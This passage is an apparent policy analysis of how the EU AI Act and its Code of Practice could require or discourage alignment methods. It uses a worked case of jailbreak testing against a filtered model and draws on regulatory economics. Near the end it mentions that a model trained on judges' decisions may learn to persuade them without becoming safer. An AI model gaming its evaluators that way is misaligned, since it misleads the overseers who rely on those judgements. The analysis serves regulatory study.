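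The incidents raised a dispute over whether the Act covers models before release, which also matters for alignment training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, when most training takes place. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected during that phase. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could normally request a change to a model's training only after release.

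On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. The last question comes closest to alignment, but a company could answer it by describing a more secure test environment without mentioning training. Virkkunen said that the AI Office had received all the replies to its August requests and was analysing them. Several outlets had already written of an investigation, but according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she still described one as a possible next step.

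By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any request for measures, binding commitments or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. No Commission decision or court judgment had interpreted "state of the art" in Article 55. The known questions concern testing, security and monitoring, and no published account mentions one about a particular alignment method.

### A worked case

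Suppose a provider releases a powerful model without refusal training. It has trained the model to follow instructions well. To prevent misuse, it filters every request and answer, and it keeps the model on its own servers, where only companies it has vetted can use it. In tests, the provider uses known jailbreaks to disguise 1,000 requests for help with weapons, and 10 get through.

Before release, if the provider is a signatory, it must explain in its Model Report why a 1% failure rate leaves the risk acceptable and how the safeguards withstand attack. It must also disclose the safeguards' main limitation, which is that the model would generally answer a request that gets past the filters. The report must list the topics on which the model is intended to refuse, and the provider will have to explain that a filter refuses requests on those topics. If the provider has not signed, it keeps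 the documentation that Annex XI requires and, if it follows the guidelines, sends the AI Office a gap analysis comparing its filters and vetting with Measure 5.1.

In a request for information, the AI Office asks why each provider did not use refusal training. The signatory can send the records it keeps under Measure 10.1, while the non-signatory may have to prepare its answer from scratch. Both could reply that refusal training made the model decline legitimate requests from biologists and added little protection once the filters were in place. That is a reasonable answer if their test data supports it. If they only wanted to release the model sooner, they have no good justification, but that alone does not breach Article 55.

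**Evaluation.** The AI Office is not satisfied and tests the model. Its experts use newer jailbreaks, and 80 of 1,000 requests get through. They also find that the answers would help someone without specialist training. The result is the same whether or not the provider signed the Code. However, the signatory had promised to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, so the AI Office will ask why it did not try the newer attacks. The AI Office can ask the non-signatory a similar question under Article 55(1)(a), but would first have to establish what the state of the art was without relying on the Code's definition.

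An 8% failure rate is not automatically a serious concern at Union level. If the provider has only 20 customers and monitors them closely, the AI Office may decide that the danger is limited. If it has thousands of customers, the Office has a much stronger case for finding a serious concern. The Commission could then request that the provider make the model withstand the newer attacks. Both versions of the provider can respond by improving the filters, and if a new test shows that this worked, the matter ends without any alignment training. If the filters keep failing, they can offer refusal training as a commitment, restrict access further or withdraw the model.

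The Commission could fine either the signatory or the non-signatory for failing to mitigate the risk, if it can prove at least negligence. The signatory can ask the Commission to consider the commitments it made under the Code, although this would be less persuasive if the signatory had ignored them. The Commission could also argue that the non-signatory never demonstrated adequate means of compliance. A provider that refused to act on the Commission's request would be in the weakest position, whether or not it had signed the Code.

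In court, both providers could argue that the Commission had punished them for choosing an unusual method. The argument would probably fail if the decision relied on the 80 successful attacks, since the Commission would have objected to the result. It would have a good chance of succeeding if the filters had worked and the decision relied only on the lack of refusal training.

If anyone could download the model, neither safeguard would work, and the provider would have to change the model itself. The Commission would also have to act early, because withdrawing the model from the market would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

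## Whether the route would spread better methods or fix existing ones in place

A provider that has to defend its choice of training method may look for a better one or copy its competitors because that is easier to defend. Economists have studied a similar choice under pollution and energy rules, which also tie duties to what technology can achieve.

### How a shared standard changes the cost

A company that adopts an expensive safety method alone can lose sales to rivals on top of paying for the method. Suppose a new alignment method costs €50 million per model and delays the release, so that a provider using it alone also loses €100 million in sales to a rival, for a total cost of €150 million. If the rival has to use the method too, both release later and neither takes customers from the other, so each pays only €50 million. A common duty can therefore lead companies to adopt a method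 that none of them would have adopted alone.

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicts that the Code will shift leading developers towards measurably safer practices. A state-of-the-art clause could repeat this shift as methods improve, without a new law each time.

The argument depends on the duty applying to all serious competitors and on the Commission enforcing it evenly. A developer that sells nothing in the EU avoids the cost. One that sells both in Europe and elsewhere would probably use the method for all its customers, because training a second model is expensive. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter a minimum standard that may also shape expectations outside Europe.

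A duty that is enforced evenly still places a heavier burden on smaller providers. €50 million is 0.125% of annual turnover for a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, but 12.5% for one with €400 million. The Code's concessions to small and medium-sized companies mainly concern reporting and internal organisation, and do not lower the standard for safety mitigations.

### When the threat of a penalty is enough

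A provider that thinks only about money would compare the method's cost, C, with the probability of receiving the maximum fine multiplied by that fine, F (3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher). The two are equal when the probability is C/F.

| | Larger provider | Smaller provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €40 billion | €400 million |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
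| Cost of the method | €50 million | €50 million |
| Chance of the full fine that equals the cost | 4.2% | None, because even a certain fine costs less |

A 4.2% chance of the full fine is enough to make the method worth buying for the larger provider. Even the maximum fine is too small to do this for the smaller provider, or for any other with a turnover below about €1.67 billion, since 3% of that amount is €50 million.

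A smaller provider may still fear losing the European market, because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. If withdrawal would cost the provider €200 million in profit, a 25% chance of it is an expected loss of €50 million, the same as the cost of the method. But the Commission would need evidence that the model was dangerous, so the threat gives a provider little reason to adopt the method if its model seems safe without it.

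The 4.2% figure probably overstates the pressure on the larger provider. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach is, and might impose only a tenth of the maximum fine. The chance of a fine would then have to be about 42% for the method to be worth its cost. The method also saves the provider money only to the extent that it reduces the risk of a fine. If the chance of the full fine is 4% without the method and 1% with it, the method saves €36 million in expected fines, which is less than it costs.

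Paying a fine does not end a provider's duty. If the provider still leaves a serious risk in place, it can face another fine or an order, so it may have to adopt the method anyway.

### Why officials may settle on common methods

An official who criticises a provider for not using a common method can point to competitors that use it successfully, which shows that the method is feasible and roughly what it costs. An official who expects a newer method has much less evidence to rely on if the provider goes to court. The Code's definition of best practice also favours existing methods, since it refers to what providers already accept.

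Providers have a similar reason to be cautious. If a model causes harm, a developer that used the usual methods can point out that everyone else did too, while one that tried something new has to explain why it departed from normal practice, even if the new method was better on average.

Environmental law offers some evidence on how to avoid fixing existing methods in place. Ambec, in *Standards for sustainable development*, notes that companies may have more flexibility under an emission standard than under one that prescribes a technology. To meet an air quality standard, for example, a power plant could install scrubbers (which clean its exhaust gases), improve combustion, burn lower-sulphur coal or switch to gas.

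Söderholm, Kinneryd and colleagues (2013) examined how Sweden regulated its metal smelters and its pulp and paper mills between 1970 and 1990. The authorities used only performance standards, which let companies choose their own solutions, and both industries moved towards far lower emissions. The study covers one country's history, so it cannot show how the same plants would have developed under other rules.

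Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from American power plant emissions, using patent data, interviews and other evidence. They found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than public research funding did. The strictness of the rules also influenced which technical path inventors followed. A demanding rule can therefore speed up innovation while steering it towards one kind of solution.

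No single feature of a rule guarantees innovation. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a literature review by an American think tank, lists twelve conditions that make it more likely, including competition, spare resources, performance standards and regulators who understand the industry well. Leading AI developers compete intensely, and the largest can afford research. The Code also mostly sets a standard of acceptable risk rather than naming a technique. But without an agreed measure of that risk, officials may instead check which methods a provider used.

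### The ratchet effect

A company that performs better than the rules require may give the regulator a reason to tighten them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It can lead a company to delay or hide improvements.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models standard-setting as a four-stage game. A regulator announces a standard, and companies decide how much to invest in meeting it more cheaply. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard, and the companies then compete for customers. If the regulator cannot promise to leave the standard alone, a company expects to lose part of the gain from its invention and invests less.

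A provider deciding whether to use a new alignment method could face the same choice. Let b be its gain from using the method on one model now, k the extra cost of having to use it on all later models, and p the chance that its example helps turn the method into a duty. Because the extra cost comes later, the provider multiplies it by a discount factor d. It uses the method if

b > d × p × k

If b is €20 million, k is €50 million and d is 0.9, the provider uses the method only if p is below about 44%. Above that, the provider does better by not using it, even though it would pay for itself today.

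In *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, Amano and Ohashi (2018) looked for this behaviour under Japan's Top Runner Program. Televisions sold in a future target year generally had to be at least as energy-efficient as the best comparable television on sale when the government set the standard. The government set the 2012 targets around February 2009. If a manufacturer launched a very efficient television before that date, it raised the future minimum for itself and its competitors.

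Amano and Ohashi used data on 854 televisions to model what consumers bought and which products manufacturers chose to launch. They then simulated what manufacturers would have done under different incentives. Manufacturers generally preferred to hold efficiency down, and policies like this one were likely to delay the best products.

The raw figures could suggest the opposite. The average television on sale reached 74.5% of the target efficiency in 2008 and 140.2% in 2011. But Amano and Ohashi warn that a jump in quality does not prove that a standard sped up innovation, since companies may have postponed some of the improvements. Their own conclusion depends on how well the model captures the manufacturers' beliefs and costs.

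*The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) examines how regulators react to good performance. Swedish authorities set a separate limit on nitrogen oxide emissions for each industrial boiler. Owners of larger boilers also paid a national tax on these emissions, which gave them a reason to go below the limit and so revealed how cheaply they could do it.

The data covered 739 boilers between 1980 and 2012, of which 516 paid the tax. The authorities revised 60% of the limits for taxed boilers and 41% of those for untaxed ones. Among taxed boilers, they were more likely to revise a limit if the boiler had beaten it by more than the median. Across all revisions, these boilers did not receive clearly stricter limits. But among boilers already running when the tax began, revisions were almost 24% stricter for those that had beaten their limits by more than the median.

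This supports one premise of the ratchet effect, that regulators notice good performance and act on it, but it does not establish that boiler owners hid what they could do. Ambec and Coria also found weak evidence that authorities were more lenient towards some boilers with equipment for reducing emissions, possibly to reward the investment.

A company may want a stricter standard if its rivals would find it harder to meet. Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher rules. In his model, this incentive can partly or wholly offset the ratchet effect when a few companies compete. Similarly, a provider with a turnover of €40 billion might welcome a duty that costs €50 million to meet if that is an eighth of a small rival's turnover.

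That would spread the method, but it could also drive smaller developers out of the market. In 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that requiring other refrigerator makers to match the efficiency of the leading one would raise antitrust problems. The television study found no sign of companies pushing standards up, even in parts of the market where their costs differed more. Puller's examples show that some companies do push standards up, but not how often.

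The ratchet is probably weaker for alignment methods under the Code than it was for televisions. A single efficient television could set the Japanese standard almost automatically, but a provider's training method becomes best practice only if other providers accept it. Leading developers also published constitutional AI and deliberative alignment voluntarily, and publishing can help a company's reputation and attract researchers. But they did so before the Commission could fine them, so their behaviour may change.

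The Code limits how much a signatory can conceal. As reproduced by Zacherl, Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to outline any new safety mitigations that the signatory intends to introduce as it develops the model over the next six months. A signatory that has decided to use a better method in that period must therefore tell the AI Office in advance. The requirement does not cover a method that the signatory has tested but does not plan to use, so it is easier to delay adopting a better method than to conceal a plan to adopt one.

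### The risk of paperwork

A vague duty may also lead a company to improve its documents more than its model. Suppose the larger provider can spend €1 million on detailed justifications that reduce its chance of the full fine by two percentage points, saving €24 million in expected fines. The alignment method costs €50 million and reduces the chance by four points, saving €48 million. The documents are a much better investment for the company, although only the method makes the model safer.

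The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in American employment law. Companies responded to broad duties not to discriminate by writing policies and setting up complaint procedures, and judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment. During the drafting of the Code, an industry submission argued that overlapping commitments would divert resources from safety work and that overly detailed ones would lock in practices that were still changing quickly.

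The AI Office can discourage providers from relying on documents alone by comparing them with test results. A provider has less reason to pay for an elegant explanation if it does not reduce the chance of a fine when the model fails those tests. The AI Office would need enough staff to run them.

### What the Code offers to providers with newer methods

The Code's recital on innovation recognises more efficient alternatives as advances if they are at least as safe. It also describes targeted methods as valuable, such as those that reduce the risk of biological weapons without making a model less useful for medicine, though it says this precision takes more technical effort.

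The recital partly addresses the worry that common methods would be fixed in place. A provider that replaces human feedback with something cheaper and equally safe can cite the recital in its defence. But the provider has to demonstrate this, which is harder for a new method than for one that competitors have used for years. The recital's sentence on alternatives also does not cover a method that is safer but less efficient, so the provider would have to argue that such a method belongs to the forefront of research.

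The recital does less to remove the ratchet effect. It describes successful innovations as "meriting consideration for wider adoption", so a provider that proves its method works gives the AI Office a reason to expect it from others. If the method is cheap for everyone to use, its inventor loses an advantage over competitors. If only the inventor can use it cheaply, wider adoption may benefit the inventor because competitors would face higher costs.

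A predictable review timetable could help better methods spread. In Ambec and Coria's model, companies reveal more about what they can do if the regulator commits in advance to how it will respond. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, and allowing emergency updates only in very rare cases. If the AI Office kept its expectations stable between reviews, a provider could benefit from a new method for a known period before the method affected anyone's duties.

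The Code's definition of the state of the art is also a reason to worry less about lock-in, because a signatory cannot meet it just by matching its competitors. The definition helps more with model evaluations, which must be state of the art, than with training.

American environmental law has gone further by setting limits that existing technology could not meet, in order to force companies to develop something better. Equitable Growth (2016) describes how the Supreme Court let states set emission limits that were not yet feasible if the states needed such limits to meet national air quality standards.

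Such rules work only if companies believe that the regulator will enforce them. In the 1970s, American carmakers insisted that they could not meet new emission standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to extend the deadlines. Two months later, according to Amano and Ohashi, a major manufacturer announced that it could introduce technology that met the standards. California also relaxed the schedule for its 1990 zero-emission vehicle requirements several times, because few such vehicles were commercially feasible.

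An emission limit gives inventors a number to aim for, even if no one can reach it yet, but the Code's reference to the forefront of research sets no such target. Providers can disagree about where the forefront is, and a new method may count as part of it because it is promising rather than because it works.

### Scalable oversight as a test case

Under this definition, scalable oversight methods such as debate and weak-to-strong supervision may never become best practice if each provider waits for another to use them in production first. Providers are unlikely to accept a method as the best way to reduce systemic risk if none of them uses it that way.

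The forefront definition avoids that circularity because it does not depend on what providers accept. Universities and public institutes can also advance the forefront, so a single company cannot hold it back by keeping its results secret.

That still does not create a duty to train with debate, because a method at the forefront may not yet be suitable for its purpose, as Anthropic's trial of weak-to-strong supervision on a commercial model suggests. The Code's precautionary principle does not create that duty either, because it calls on signatories to consider likely future developments when they identify risks, but not to adopt unproven mitigations.

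Scalable oversight could enter the state of the art sooner through testing. Suppose a model writes programs that are too long for human testers to check, and the provider needs to know whether it hides dangerous code in them. If research showed that testers found more of this code when a second model argued against the first, this method, called debate, could count as a state-of-the-art evaluation technique. Signatories would then have to use it or a technique at least as advanced.

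This could also make debate cheaper to use in training. Suppose €35 million of the €50 million in the earlier example pays for software and trained judges, and the other €15 million pays for using their judgements to train the model. A provider that has already spent the €35 million on evaluations would need to spend only the remaining €15 million. For the larger provider, that equals the expected cost of a 1.25% chance of the maximum fine, compared with 4.2% for the full €50 million.

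The provider would have to keep some tests separate from training, because a model trained on the judges' decisions may learn to persuade them without becoming safer. Measure 3.5, as reproduced by Zacherl, also bars signatories from training models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission.

Planning duties could also spread better methods, but more slowly. A signatory's Framework must estimate when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached, and outline the mitigations needed at each tier. If a future tier covers models whose work people can no longer check, the signatory must explain how it would supervise them. It could name scalable oversight, but it could also plan to restrict the models or not release them.

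If a provider showed that debate works on a commercial model, the AI Office could more easily expect every provider to use it. This may discourage the provider from running the trial or publishing the result. A publicly funded trial would avoid this problem, but its researchers would need access to a leading model and enough computing power to train it.
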